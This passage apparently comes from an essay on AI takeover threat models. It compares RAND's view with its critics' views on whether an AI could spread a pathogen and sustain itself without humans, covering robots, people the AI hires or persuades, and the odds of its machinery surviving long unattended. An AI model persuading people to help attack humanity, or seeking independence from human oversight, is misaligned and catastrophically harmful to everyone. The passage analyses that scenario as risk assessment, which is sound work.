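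On timing, RAND and its critics differ most about robots. RAND thought that generally capable robots would have to be common before an AI could spread a pathogen without human help. Existential Risk Observatory replied that such robots might not be far off, and that an AI could hire or persuade people in the meantime. Those people could help during an attack, but they couldn't do the upkeep an AI would need after they died. In Critch and Tsimerman's stories, humanoid robots become common in 2027, and by 2029 robots are mining and manufacturing enough to build more robots. Nobody has yet publicly shown a mine, a chip factory and a power station supplying one another for years without staff.

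Such a demonstration would reveal far more about duration tolerance than a longer time horizon would. Thirty years contain about 16,400 periods of 16 hours. For an even chance of getting through all of them, an AI's machinery could have no more than about a 1 in 24,000 chance of an unrecoverable breakdown in each period. A test that lasts a few days, with engineers nearby, cannot detect a failure rate that low.
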